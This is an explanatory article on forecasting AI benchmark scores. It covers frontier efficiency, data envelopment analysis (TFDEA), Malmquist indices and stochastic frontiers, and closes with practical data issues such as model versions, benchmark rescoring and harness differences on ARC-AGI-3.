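# Forecasting AI benchmark progress from frontier efficiency and annualised rates of improvement

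## What are the frontier, frontier efficiency and an annualised rate of improvement?

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred exam questions with known answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model solves. Benchmark forecasting means estimating what score models will reach by a later date, or when a model will first reach a given score. Forecasters often take the best results at each date, which they call the frontier, work out how far the frontier moves in a year, and project that rate forward.

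### Drawing the frontier

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public record on AI progress, Costa (2026) treats a benchmark score as the joint product of the model, the benchmark version, the prompts and software around the model, the computing budget during the test, the method of judging answers and the date. The surrounding software alone can change a score substantially. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified with a deliberately simple set of tools. It solved about 33% of the problems, while the best public result with the same model was 62.2%.

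The simplest frontier is the highest score to date. Suppose four models come out in turn and score 45%, 60%, 54% and 72%. The frontier starts at 45%, rises to 60%, stays at 60% when the third model comes out, and rises to 72% with the fourth. This frontier never falls, and the third model is never on it because the second had already scored higher.

A record of this kind mixes two sorts of progress, because a developer can raise a score by finding better methods or by spending more. To separate them, a forecaster can draw the frontier as the highest score at each level of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model) or at each price of running the model on a task. Pimpale and colleagues give a rule that works with either release date or compute on the horizontal axis of a graph and score on the vertical axis: a model is on the frontier if no other model is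 both further left and higher up. With release dates, the rule yields the running record. With compute, a small model that scores 50% can be on the frontier even when the record is 90%, provided that no model has scored higher with less compute.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) defines the frontier as a high percentile of the scores at each level of compute, such as the 98th, rather than the highest score. The highest score tends to rise merely because more developers have tried, and one lucky training run can set it. A percentile is closer to what a competent developer can expect to reach with that much compute. The right choice seems to depend on the question. Someone forecasting when any model will pass 90% needs the highest score, even if a lucky run set it, while a percentile is more useful to someone planning a training run.

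### Distance from the frontier

Frontier efficiency is a model's score as a share of what the frontier achieves with the same resources. A model on the frontier has an efficiency of 1. A model that scores 54% when the best comparable model scores 72% has an efficiency of 54/72, or 0.75. The inverse of efficiency is the output factor, written φ, which is the factor by which the model's score would have to grow to reach the frontier. In this example, φ is 72/54, or about 1.33.

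A model's frontier efficiency depends on which models count as comparable. Suppose both of these models cost one dollar per task, and a third scores 85% at ten dollars per task. If price counts as a resource, the third model isn't comparable to the first, whose efficiency remains 0.75. If the forecaster ignores price, the first model's efficiency drops to 54/85, or 0.64. Both figures are valid, but only the 0.75 figure takes price into account.

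When models are compared on several resources or several kinds of performance, there may be no single model to compare with. Data envelopment analysis (DEA) is a mathematical method for that case, which builds the frontier from the observed cases and measures how far each of the others falls short of it. *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis* (Zhou, Zachariah and colleagues, 2022) applies DEA to 14 language models. In its introductory example, a model that reaches high accuracy with little training data counts as more efficient than one that needs more data for the same accuracy or one that reaches lower accuracy with the same data. The paper's formulas measure how far a model's inputs could shrink without loss of performance. The output factor instead measures how far the score could grow with the inputs held fixed, so a model's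 two efficiencies can differ.

*Technology Trajectory Mapping Using Data Envelopment Analysis* (Lim and Anderson, 2016) compares real flat-panel displays with the 2012 frontier on eight characteristics, including size, weight, resolution and brightness. A ViewSonic panel from 1998 had an output factor of 1.783, meaning that it would have needed at least 78% more of every characteristic to compete. Its efficiency was therefore 1/1.783, or about 56%. A Samsung panel from 2007 had an efficiency of 151%. An efficiency above 100% is possible when the analyst leaves a product out of the frontier it is compared with. Here it means that a five-year-old panel still outperformed the frontier formed by the other panels, so the newest product is not always on the frontier.

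A model's efficiency falls as the frontier improves. A model that held the record a year ago with 60% had an efficiency of 1 at the time. If the record is now 72%, that model's efficiency is 60/72, or about 0.83. The inverse, 1.2, is the factor by which the frontier improved over the year. This factor, expressed per year, is the annualised rate of change, γ. For other intervals, the forecaster raises the factor to the power of one divided by the number of years. The same rise from 60% to 72% gives a γ of 1.44 if it took six months and about 1.10 if it took two years.

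### Three ways to state a year's progress

That year's rise from 60% to 72% can be described as a factor of 1.2, as 12 percentage points, or as a change in the odds of success, which are the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed. The odds rose from 60/40, or 1.5, to 72/28, or about 2.57, a factor of about 1.71.

As descriptions of the past year the three are equivalent. As forecasts they are not, because each of them holds something different constant from then on:

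| Held constant each year | After one more year | After two | After three | Time from 72% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 12 points | 84% | 96% | 108% | 1.5 years |
| Score times 1.2 | 86% | 104% | 124% | 1.2 years |
| Odds times 1.71 | 82% | 88% | 93% | 2.3 years |

Two of the three lines pass 100%, which is an impossible score. For a target of 99%, the forecasts differ much more: a little over two years at 12 points a year, less than two at a constant factor in the score, and almost seven at a constant factor in the odds. Past data may not help much in choosing between the rules, because one year before the 60% score they give 48%, 50% and 47%, and ordinary noise in the scores could easily hide such small differences.

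Forecasters usually work with the logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds. On this scale 50% is zero, lower scores are negative, and 0% and 100% are never reached. If the odds grow by a constant factor each year, the log-odds rise by a constant amount, so steady progress becomes a straight line. Adding one unit raises a score from 50% to 73%, and adding another raises it only to 88%.

There is an argument for this scale beyond its good manners at the edges. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reason that a score should rise roughly in proportion to a model's ability as long as the benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard for it, and should flatten out smoothly at both ends. The result is an S-shaped curve:

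score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steep the curve is, and σ is the logistic function. The logistic function is the inverse of log-odds, so the log-odds of the score equal α(C − D). If the ability of the best models grows by a constant amount each year, the log-odds of the best score do too. The curve runs from 0% to 100%, but the real limits may be different. Ho and colleagues note that pure guessing earns 25% on questions with four options, and that faulty questions can keep the highest attainable score below 100%.

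Costa provides evidence that the choice of scale matters in practice. He took six models with scores on both MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its successor MMLU-Pro, and fitted a line from the old scores to the new. A slope of 1 means that a gap between two models is equally wide on both tests. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds, 1.31 in percentages and 1.98 in the logarithm of the score, which is the scale to use if scores grow by a constant factor. If the same relation held over time, a yearly gain in log-odds would be almost the same on both tests, but a yearly factor of 1.2 in the MMLU score would become about 1.44 on MMLU-Pro. Six models are very few (the 95% interval for the log-odds slope runs from 0.79 to 1.16), and Costa adds that a scale is not correct merely because it keeps scores within their limits.

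The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem*, on the forum LessWrong, takes this doubt further by arguing that most benchmark scores have no natural unit. Equal distances on the vertical axis may therefore not represent equal amounts of progress, and slopes and apparent turning points may come from the scoring. The same applies to log-odds. This problem weakens a forecast of the score itself less than it weakens claims about what the score represents, but recognising it doesn't help a forecaster decide which line to extend.

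### Why the best models, and what a projection assumes

An average over all models is easier to estimate than a frontier because there are more data, but it depends heavily on what developers happen to release. A year with many small, cheap models can pull the average down even as the best model improves. Pimpale and colleagues also favour following the best models because they determine which tasks people can automate at a given time and are the most likely to bring new risks. However, estimates of the frontier are noisy because only a handful of models ever set a record.

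Projection then rests on two assumptions. The first is that the rate persists. Ho and colleagues call their own three-year extrapolation naive because it leaves out the causes of the trend, which may weaken or strengthen. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research organisation Epoch AI fitted several candidate curves to four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently due to models trained to reason at length before they answer. Extrapolating the older rate would have underestimated progress on those three measures.

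The other assumption is that the measure stays comparable. When the research organisation METR revised its measure of how long a task AI systems can complete, Costa compared seven systems on both versions and found a slope of 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Joining old results to new ones as if nothing had changed would therefore probably distort the rate. Less visible changes break comparability too:

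- Saturation is the state in which top scores lie so near a benchmark's attainable maximum that it no longer separates the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found it in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined.
- Data leakage, or contamination, is the entry of test items or their answers into a model's training data or into what the model can look up during the test. It can raise a score with no matching gain in ability.

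Forecasters usually check a method by backtesting it. They apply it to past data, using only what was known at the time, and compare the forecast with what followed. Pimpale and colleagues, for example, sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted their curves to the earliest group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on.

### From Moore's law to language models

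Technology forecasters have long extended trend lines, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes this as probably the most widely used statistical technique in the field. The paper's best-known example is Moore's law. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, tracked several properties of computer chips and found that the number of transistors per chip followed a regular curve. The curve predicted so well that the American industry association later based its technology roadmap on it. In AI, the standard example of success is chess. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Both were simple frontier forecasts, and they had an advantage that benchmark forecasts lack, because neither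 transistor counts nor chess ratings stop at 100%.

Most products cannot be described by a single number. A display can be lighter but dimmer than its rival, and a trend line through either property alone misses the trade-off. Lim and Anderson trace the attempts to account for several properties together. In 1973 Alexander and Nelson used regression to fit a flat surface through them, and in 1985 Dodson replaced it with part of an ellipsoid. Both methods required the analyst to choose the shape of the frontier in advance. Data envelopment analysis (DEA), which Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes introduced in 1978 to compare the efficiency of organisations, does not require a formula for that shape. In 2001 Anderson, Hollingsworth and Inman added time to DEA and presented technology forecasting using DEA (TFDEA), which estimates how fast the frontier moves and uses that rate to predict when future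 products will appear. *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982*, by Inman, Anderson and Harmon, later compared TFDEA with an established regression model on the same aircraft data.

Zhou et al. brought DEA to language models in 2022, but used it to compare existing models rather than predict new ones. In 2025, Pimpale et al. and Ho et al. forecast the frontier using trend lines and S-curves instead of DEA.

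## How does frontier efficiency become a dated forecast?

TFDEA estimates how fast the frontier moves from how far former record-holders have fallen behind it since their release. A model that doesn't exist yet lies ahead of the frontier, and the forecaster calculates how many years of progress at that speed would close the gap. Both distances come from the same optimisation problem, which is the core of DEA.

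### Measuring distance with a linear programme

DEA compares a model k with a mix of existing models. Each model j has inputs xᵢⱼ, such as its price per task, and outputs yᵣⱼ, such as its scores on one or more benchmarks. The unknowns are the output factor φ and the weight λⱼ of each model in the mix. The problem is to make φ as large as possible under four conditions:

- Σⱼ λⱼxᵢⱼ ≤ xᵢₖ for every input i, so the mix uses no more of any input than model k.
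- Σⱼ λⱼyᵣⱼ ≥ φyᵣₖ for every output r, so the mix achieves at least φ times each of model k's outputs.
- Σⱼ λⱼ = 1, so the weights add up to 1.
- λⱼ ≥ 0 for every model j, so no weight is negative.

*Choosing Effective Dates From Multiple Optima in Technology Forecasting* (Lim, Anderson and Inman, 2014) uses this form of the problem for TFDEA. The problem is a linear programme, meaning that every expression in it is a sum of unknowns multiplied by known numbers, and standard software solves it quickly. It is output-oriented, so the inputs stay fixed while all the outputs grow by the same factor.

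Three invented models show how the mixing works:

| Model | Price per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 40% |
| B | $4 | 70% |
| C | $2 | 45% |

No other model is both cheaper and better than C, so C is on the frontier if the forecaster compares models only one at a time. DEA also compares C with mixes of models, which puts it below the frontier. A mix of two-thirds A and one-third B costs $2 and scores 50%, which gives C a φ of 50/45, or 1.11, and an efficiency of 0.9. A user could achieve this mix by sending a random two-thirds of the tasks to A and the rest to B. The mix is harder to defend when the input is training compute, because nobody can train two-thirds of one model and a third of another.

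The survey *Operational Research* (2023) describes such a frontier as enclosing all the observations. It assumes that anyone who can reach a result can also do worse or use more resources, and that any mix of achievable results is achievable. The frontier extends beyond the data only as far as these assumptions, and one about scale, require. The result is a best-practice frontier, which marks the best anyone has done, though better may be possible.

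Requiring the weights to add up to 1 gives variable returns to scale. Without that condition, returns are constant, and the mix can contain any multiple of a model. C would then be compared with two copies of A, which together cost $2 and "score" 80%, and its φ would rise to 1.78. B would be compared with four copies of A, which "score" 160%. Constant returns may suit a factory that can double its output by adding a second production line, but doubling the money spent on a task doesn't double the share of tasks solved.

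In *Applying Technology Forecasting to New Product Development Target Setting of LCD Panels*, Lim, Runde and Anderson (2013) rejected constant returns for a similar reason. Their inputs were a display's weight and frame width per inch of screen, and doubling both does not produce a realistic display with twice the size, resolution and contrast.

When all models have the same inputs, both assumptions give the same φ, which on a single benchmark is the best score divided by the model's own score. Inman, Anderson and Harmon gave every aircraft in their fighter-jet study the same input, a constant 1.

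### From old record-holders to a yearly rate

TFDEA solves the linear programme repeatedly, with different sets of models in the mix. A forecaster working at date T goes through six steps:

1. Compute φ for each model k against the models available at its own release date, tₖ. If φ is 1, model k was on the frontier when it came out.
2. Compute φ for the same model against everything available at date T.
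3. Find the effective date Eₖ, the weighted average release date of the models in the mix: Eₖ = Σⱼ λⱼtⱼ / Σⱼ λⱼ. With variable returns the denominator is 1.
4. For each model that was on the frontier at release and has since fallen behind it, compute the annualised rate of change: γₖ = φₖ^(1/(Eₖ − tₖ)), using φ from step 2.
5. Take the arithmetic mean of these rates, γ̄.
6. For a future target, compute φ against the frontier at date T. Since the target outperforms that frontier, φ is now below 1. The forecast date is E + ln(1/φ)/ln γ̄, where E is the effective date of the mix that the target is compared with.

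Step 4 converts total growth into yearly growth in the usual way. Step 6 uses logarithms to find how many years the frontier needs at the rate γ̄ to grow by a factor of 1/φ, which brings it to the target.

The method once skipped the first step and assumed that every product was state of the art at release. *Further Examination of Moore's Law with Data Envelopment Analysis* (Anderson, Färe and colleagues, 2002) dropped that assumption. If a product was already behind at release, its later distance from the frontier reflects both its own shortcomings and the frontier's progress. Step 4 also excludes products still on the frontier, because nothing has surpassed them yet.

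This can leave few data points. Of the 389 displays that Lim, Runde and Anderson collected, 88 were on the frontier at release and only 30 could be used to calculate a rate. The mean rate was 1.1697, or 17% improvement a year up to 2007. One Samsung panel with a very thin frame had a φ of 0.371 against the 2007 frontier. At the mean rate, the frontier would take ln(1/0.371)/ln 1.1697, or about 6.3 years, to reach that panel, so the forecast was early 2013, but Samsung released it in 2009.

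Step 6 uses super-efficiency, which measures a product against a frontier that excludes it. Andersen and Petersen introduced the idea in 1993, according to *Are Economically Advanced Countries More Efficient in Basic and Applied Research?* (2024). If the frontier included the future model, φ could never fall below 1 and there would be no lead to convert into years.

The sources differ in whether they use φ or its reciprocal. *R TFDEA Package* (Shott, 2013), a program for the whole calculation, converts every value to an efficiency, 1/φ, so future products score above 1 and the date formula uses the logarithm of the efficiency itself. *Technology Forecasting using Data Envelopment Analysis in Stata* (Lee and Lee, 2019) describes the super-efficiency of a frontier product as greater than 1, but its date formula, the one in step 6, needs a value below 1, and its table gives the F-22 fighter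 0.900. Using a value from one convention in the other's formula gives a date in the past.

A rate can also be labelled with the wrong unit of time. Lee and Lee date mobile phones by quarter and report an "annual" rate of 1.021. Because the exponent is measured in quarters, this must be the quarterly rate, which compounds to about 8.7% growth a year.

### A worked example

Suppose the best scores on an invented benchmark are 40% in year 0, 60% in year 1 and 72% in year 2, all from models with equal inputs. A forecaster makes the calculation in year 2:

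| Score | Release (year) | φ at release | φ in year 2 | Effective date | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 72/40 = 1.8 | 2 | 1.8^(1/2) = 1.342 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 72/60 = 1.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 72% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | none |

The mean rate is 1.271. For a target of 90%, φ is 72/90, or 0.8. The waiting time is ln 1.25 / ln 1.271, or 0.93 years, which puts the forecast at year 2.93.

The same formula gives year 3.77 for a score of 110%. Neither the linear programme nor the growth formula has a ceiling, so the forecaster has to supply one, for instance by first converting the scores to another scale. The display forecasts had a milder version of this problem. Lim and colleagues started from a 41-inch screen, the state of the art in 2012, and applied five years of growth by a factor of 1.1697 a year. This gave 90 inches for 2017, but they noted that living rooms were unlikely to grow much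 in that time.

The mean of 1.271 is lower than the actual yearly growth factor from 40% to 72%, which was 1.342, because the two rates overlap. The first covers both years and the second covers the slower second year again, so recent progress counts more heavily. That could be an advantage if the pace is changing, but it also means the rates are not independent, so thirty of them contain less information than thirty separate measurements would.

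A short interval between records distorts the forecast more. If a model had scored 66% a tenth of a year (about five weeks) before the 72% record, φ for that interval would be only 1.09, but the formula would raise it to the tenth power and give a γ of 2.39. The mean would jump to 1.64, and the forecast for 90% would move from year 2.93 to year 2.45, even though the frontier still rose from 40% to 72% in the same two years. Shott's program discards rates above 10 as numerically unstable, but it would keep this one. When developers release record models weeks apart, a mean that weights each rate by the length of its interval seems safer than a simple average.

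### Which date does the frontier have?

In the example, the forecast is made on the effective date, year 2. If a year passes without a new record and the forecaster repeats the calculation in year 3, the mix still consists of the 72% model from year 2. The effective date therefore remains year 2, γ̄ remains 1.271, and the forecast for 90% remains year 2.93, which has already passed.

Lim, Anderson and Inman call this treatment a dynamic frontier year and trace it to Inman's 2004 dissertation. The original TFDEA used a static frontier year, which is the date of the analysis. With a static date of 3, the two rates fall to 1.216 and 1.095, their mean falls to 1.156, and the forecast becomes year 4.54. The static version counts the empty year as slow progress, while the dynamic version leaves it out. The better choice depends on whether progress has stopped or the next release just hasn't come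 out yet, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

Dynamic dates can also produce an impossible rate. The Boeing 777-200ER was on the frontier when it entered the airliner data in 1997. By 2007 a mix of other airliners surpassed it by about 1%, but that mix contained so many older aircraft that its effective date was 1995.8, more than a year before the 777-200ER's. The exponent was therefore negative and γ was 0.992, implying that technology had regressed. Lim and colleagues found that including this value in an earlier study had lowered the average rate and worsened the forecasts. Shott's program drops such cases.

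### Targets without a comparison

A forecaster may want to know when a model will score 80% at a price of 50 cents per task. If the cheapest existing model costs $1 per task, every mix of existing models whose weights add up to 1 costs at least $1. No mix meets the condition on inputs, so the linear programme has no solution, a problem called infeasible super-efficiency. It matters for language models because price forecasts are often about models cheaper than any that exist.

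Constant returns would avoid the problem by allowing half a copy of the $1 model, but this implies the unrealistic scaling described above. An input-oriented programme, which holds the score fixed and measures how far the price differs from the frontier's, helps only sometimes. It needs a mix of models that scores at least 80%, so it has no solution either if no existing model reaches 80%.

A missing solution should not be treated as an infinitely large lead. *Ranking efficient units in DEA* explains that infeasibility does not necessarily mean the highest super-efficiency when the measure represents input savings or output surplus, and suggests using both orientations to describe such cases. *Technology Forecasting Using DEA in the Presence of Infeasibility* (Lim, 2018) adds to TFDEA a modified super-efficiency model that gives the original score where the original programme has a solution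 and a usable score where it doesn't. Lim tested the model on the display data and judged the forecasts for previously infeasible targets reasonable.

Shott's program skips targets without a finite super-efficiency. The average error of the remaining forecasts therefore excludes the products least like their predecessors, whose dates are probably among the hardest to forecast.

### Several solutions, several dates

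Even when the best φ is unique, more than one mix may achieve it. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a product planned for 2013 that performs 1.67 times as well as the frontier of 2011. At 15% progress a year, that lead equals 3.655 years of progress. One mix of existing products has an average date of 2010.4 and gives a forecast of 2014, which would make the plan ambitious. Another mix with exactly the same performance has an average date of 2008.5 and gives a forecast of 2012, which would make the plan late.

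Software picks one of the tied mixes more or less arbitrarily. For the F-14 fighter, the tied solutions allow any forecast between 1977 and 1980, and three standard solvers gave different average errors on the same fighter data. The fix is to solve the problem twice, first to find the best φ for each product, then with those values fixed to choose the mixes with either the earliest or the latest effective dates. Either rule made the three solvers agree. The earliest dates gave smaller errors for both fighters and airliners, but Lim and colleagues thought two applications were too few for a general recommendation.

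Benchmark scores tie easily because they are often rounded. Suppose one model had already scored 72% in year 1.5 and another matched it in year 2. With the latest effective dates, the forecast for 90% is year 2.93, as before. With the earliest, the same progress took less time, so the mean rate rises to 1.46 and the forecast is year 2.09. For a single record score, there is a good argument for using the earliest date, since the frontier reached 72% then. With several inputs or benchmarks, the choice is less clear, and it is safest to report both forecasts.

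The airliner data also show how sensitive forecast dates are to the estimated rate of improvement when progress is slow. Choosing the earliest rather than the latest effective dates raised the mean improvement only from about 0.20% to about 0.21% a year, but it moved the forecast for the Boeing 787-9 from 2024.3 to 2022.4. The formula divides by ln γ̄, which is close to zero when the frontier hardly moves, so a tiny error in the rate shifts the forecast by years.

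### Extreme weights and unlike products

Every linear programme has a second form, called its dual, with the same optimum. In DEA, the dual attaches weights to the inputs and outputs instead of to the models, and each model gets the weights that give it the best efficiency score. This helps when people disagree about how much each benchmark matters, but it has odd results. If one model scores 80% on both of two benchmarks, and a specialist with equal inputs scores 81% on one and 20% on the other, the specialist is on the frontier, with a φ of 1, because DEA can give its bad benchmark no weight.

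Restricting the weights fixes this. If the second benchmark must count at least a third as much as the first, the specialist's φ rises from 1 to 1.22. Lim and Anderson (2013), in *Incorporating Value Judgment in Technology Forecasting Using Data Envelopment Analysis*, add such restrictions to TFDEA and apply them to displays. However, someone must then choose the limits, and DEA originally appealed to people because it required no such choice.

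More benchmarks make the problem worse. Each new output adds a condition to the linear programme, which can only lower φ or leave it unchanged. With enough benchmarks, nearly every model leads on at least one and stays on the frontier for a long time. Such a model may never yield a rate, or may yield a very low one when another model surpasses it.

A single mean rate also gives wrong dates when product groups improve at different speeds. Suppose small models improve by a factor of 1.6 a year and large ones by 1.2. A score 25% above the frontier should then take about six months for a small model and fifteen for a large one. The mean rate of 1.4 predicts about eight months for both, which is too late for small models and too early for large ones.

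Lim and Anderson (2014), in *Improving Forecast Accuracy by a Segmented Rate of Change in Technology Forecasting*, therefore estimate a local rate for each segment of the frontier. In Shott's implementation, the local rate for each product now on the frontier is the average rate of the older products it has helped to surpass, weighted by its share in the mixes that surpassed them. A future target's rate is the weighted average of the rates of the products in its own comparison mix. Lim and Anderson backtested the idea on six earlier applications and found it more accurate than a single rate. However, local rates are based on fewer products. If a segment has only two surpassed models, either one can change the rate substantially, which is a serious limitation for young benchmarks.

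Segments do not help when the whole frontier slows down, as it did for displays. Progress was fast up to 2007, and 76 of the 85 later displays came out after their forecast dates. Lim, Anderson and Inman report that Durmusoglu and Dereli responded to this kind of problem by fitting a cubic curve to the rate of change. A cubic can follow a slowdown that has already begun, but it also bends sharply outside the data, so it may forecast the next few years poorly.

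### The Malmquist index

Economists had a closely related way to measure a moving frontier before TFDEA existed. The Malmquist index, which Caves, Christensen and Diewert introduced in 1982, measures how the productivity of a firm or country changes between two periods. It is useful because the change splits into two factors. One is the movement of the frontier, and the other is the firm or country's own movement towards or away from it, usually called catching up.

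Let eₛ(t) be the efficiency of the unit's period-t result against the period-s frontier. The index M is then

M = [e₂(2)/e₁(1)] × √([e₁(2)/e₂(2)] × [e₁(1)/e₂(1)])

The first bracket measures catching up, and the square root measures frontier movement. For example, a developer's best score rises from 45% to 63% while the record rises from 60% to 72%, with inputs unchanged. The developer's efficiency rises from 0.75 to 0.875, a factor of about 1.17, and the frontier moves by a factor of 72/60, or 1.2. The product of the two factors is 1.4, which equals the growth in the developer's score. The square root averages measurements of the frontier's movement at the unit's old and new positions, because a frontier with several inputs can move further in some places than in others.

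*Productivity Growth, Technical Progress, and Efficiency Change in Industrialized Countries* (Färe, Grosskopf and colleagues, 1994) applied the split to 17 countries between 1979 and 1988. Productivity growth in the United States was slightly above average and came entirely from technical change. Japan had the fastest growth, and almost half of it came from catching up. A frontier forecast would miss that part, because a country can catch up without moving the frontier.

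TFDEA uses only the frontier part of the Malmquist index. An old language model doesn't improve after its release, so any loss of efficiency must come from the frontier moving. If the model started with an efficiency of 1, the φ in step 2 is exactly the frontier's movement measured from the model's position. A full Malmquist index would need a unit that exists in both periods, such as a developer or a family of models. It would help measure how quickly a laggard is catching up with the frontier, but it adds little to a forecast of the record score.

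Researchers also disagree about how to make this split. Simar and Wilson (2019), in *Central limit theorems and inference for sources of productivity change*, trace the formula above to work from 1992 and note that its second factor measures the frontier's shift correctly only under constant returns. Under variable returns, parts of the frontier can move while the constant-returns frontier stays still. In 1997, Ray and Desli proposed a version that measures the variable-returns frontier directly, but it required a new term for changes of scale, and Färe and colleagues objected that this term could misidentify the scale properties of the technology. TFDEA avoids this dispute because it does not separate out a scale effect.

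Simar and Wilson also note that researchers summarise these indices with geometric means, which preserve their multiplicative character. TFDEA uses the arithmetic mean of γ, which is never lower than the geometric mean and so tends to give slightly earlier dates. The difference is negligible in the worked example (1.271 against 1.269), but it grows when the individual rates are far apart.

### Allowing for noise

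DEA treats every score as exact, with no allowance for sampling error. Suppose ten models each have a true success rate of 70% on a benchmark of 500 questions. Each score has a standard error of about two points, and the highest of the ten will be around 73% on average. DEA puts the frontier at that highest score and counts the other nine models as inefficient, although all ten are equally good. These errors also affect the estimated rate of change, particularly over short intervals.

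Stochastic frontier analysis, which two groups of economists introduced independently in 1977, treats part of each deviation as luck. In a version suited to forecasting, with one input and a yearly trend, the equation is

ln yᵢ = β₀ + β₁ ln xᵢ + β₂tᵢ + vᵢ − uᵢ

Here yᵢ is the score of model i, xᵢ its input and tᵢ its release date. Noise, vᵢ, can be positive or negative, while uᵢ is the model's real shortfall from the frontier and can't be negative. The coefficient β₂ corresponds to TFDEA's rate, with γ = e^β₂, and its estimate uses all the models, including those that never set a record. A single lucky score then shifts the frontier much less than in TFDEA.

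This requires assumptions that DEA does not. The analyst has to choose the shape of the frontier and a probability distribution for the shortfalls, and the usual equation handles only one output. Its frontier, like TFDEA's, can exceed 100%.

In return, it offers a statement of uncertainty. Standard TFDEA gives a date without a margin of error, and Lee and Lee list the interpretation of results, or inference, among the method's open challenges. Simar and Wilson find the same gap in applied work on the Malmquist index, most of which attempts no statistical inference. They also show that the usual confidence interval formulas are invalid for this index when there is more than one input and one output.

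There may be too few observations of language models for stochastic frontier analysis to work reliably. The method distinguishes shortfall from noise mainly by whether the deviations are lopsided, since noise falls on both sides of the frontier and real shortfalls only on one. Pimpale and colleagues used 38 models for their forecasts, and in a sample of that size the deviations can easily look lopsided by chance, or look balanced even when the shortfalls are real.

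## What data does such a forecast need?

The calculations so far need only a score, a date and perhaps a price for each model. A forecaster who records only these can mistake a change in the test for progress.

### Model versions and release dates

Each score needs a version identifier as well as a product name, because different versions of a model can share a name. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and a new version under the same name on 22 October. If the record holds only the name, the October version's score could be dated to June, four months too early. Epoch AI's benchmarking hub, a public collection of scores, uses identifiers such as gpt-4-0613, whose last four digits give the version's date.

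A forecast should date each score by the model's public release, because testing may come weeks or months later. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8% and that Anthropic's Fable had not yet been tested. But Claude Fable 5 came out on 1 July and Sol on 9 July, according to Kaliaperumal's *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* later put "Fable-class" models at around 20%.

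Sol set a record if models are ordered by test date, but not if they are ordered by release date, in which case TFDEA would not calculate a rate of improvement from it. This assumes that the two scores are comparable, which is uncertain because The Decoder still calls 7.8% the previous record.

### Benchmark versions

On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed the scoring of ARC-AGI-3 and issued new versions of 15 games (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). A model's credit for a level is the square of the ratio of human moves to model moves. The human count used to come from the second-best player on each level and now comes from the median player. If the second-best player needed 20 moves, the median player 30 and a model 60, the model's credit rises from (20/60)², or 11%, to (30/60)², or 25%, with no change in its play.

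ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives a good reason for the change: under the old measure, one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score. But scores from before and after April don't belong in the same series.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro originally had the best score at launch, 0.37%. After the rescoring, the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists Gemini at 0.40% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 0.50%, which makes Opus the leader. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, Alberto called it the highest score recorded at the time. It beat the original top score but not the revised one, so a forecaster would count GPT-5.5 as having been on the frontier only if they had saved the original launch scores.

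The choice also affects the growth factor. Claude Opus 5 later scored 30.2%, which is 82 times the old launch record and 60 times the new one. The two gains are almost identical in percentage points. Forecasters who use growth factors therefore need to be especially careful about scores near zero.

A benchmark may also have several sets of tasks, so the record has to name the set used for each score. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper better. Because it is unclear which set is harder, a score on one cannot safely be converted into a score on the other. Epoch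 AI's hub handles a similar problem well by listing the original and corrected versions of FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, as separate benchmarks.

### Harnesses, effort and budgets

The harness is the software, prompts, tools and budget with which a tester runs a model. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one new model on two harnesses. On the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, a step called compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers:

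| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $100) | Provider Adapter cost (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

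Someone who recorded only "GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3" could enter a score anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%. The effort setting is also a poor substitute for the cost, because on both harnesses the run with no reasoning effort cost the most and the run with maximum effort cost the least. All twelve runs cost more than $10,000, although ARC Prize's testing policy caps a single run at that amount. A forecaster who relied on the policy instead of the recorded cost would put Astra in the wrong budget class.

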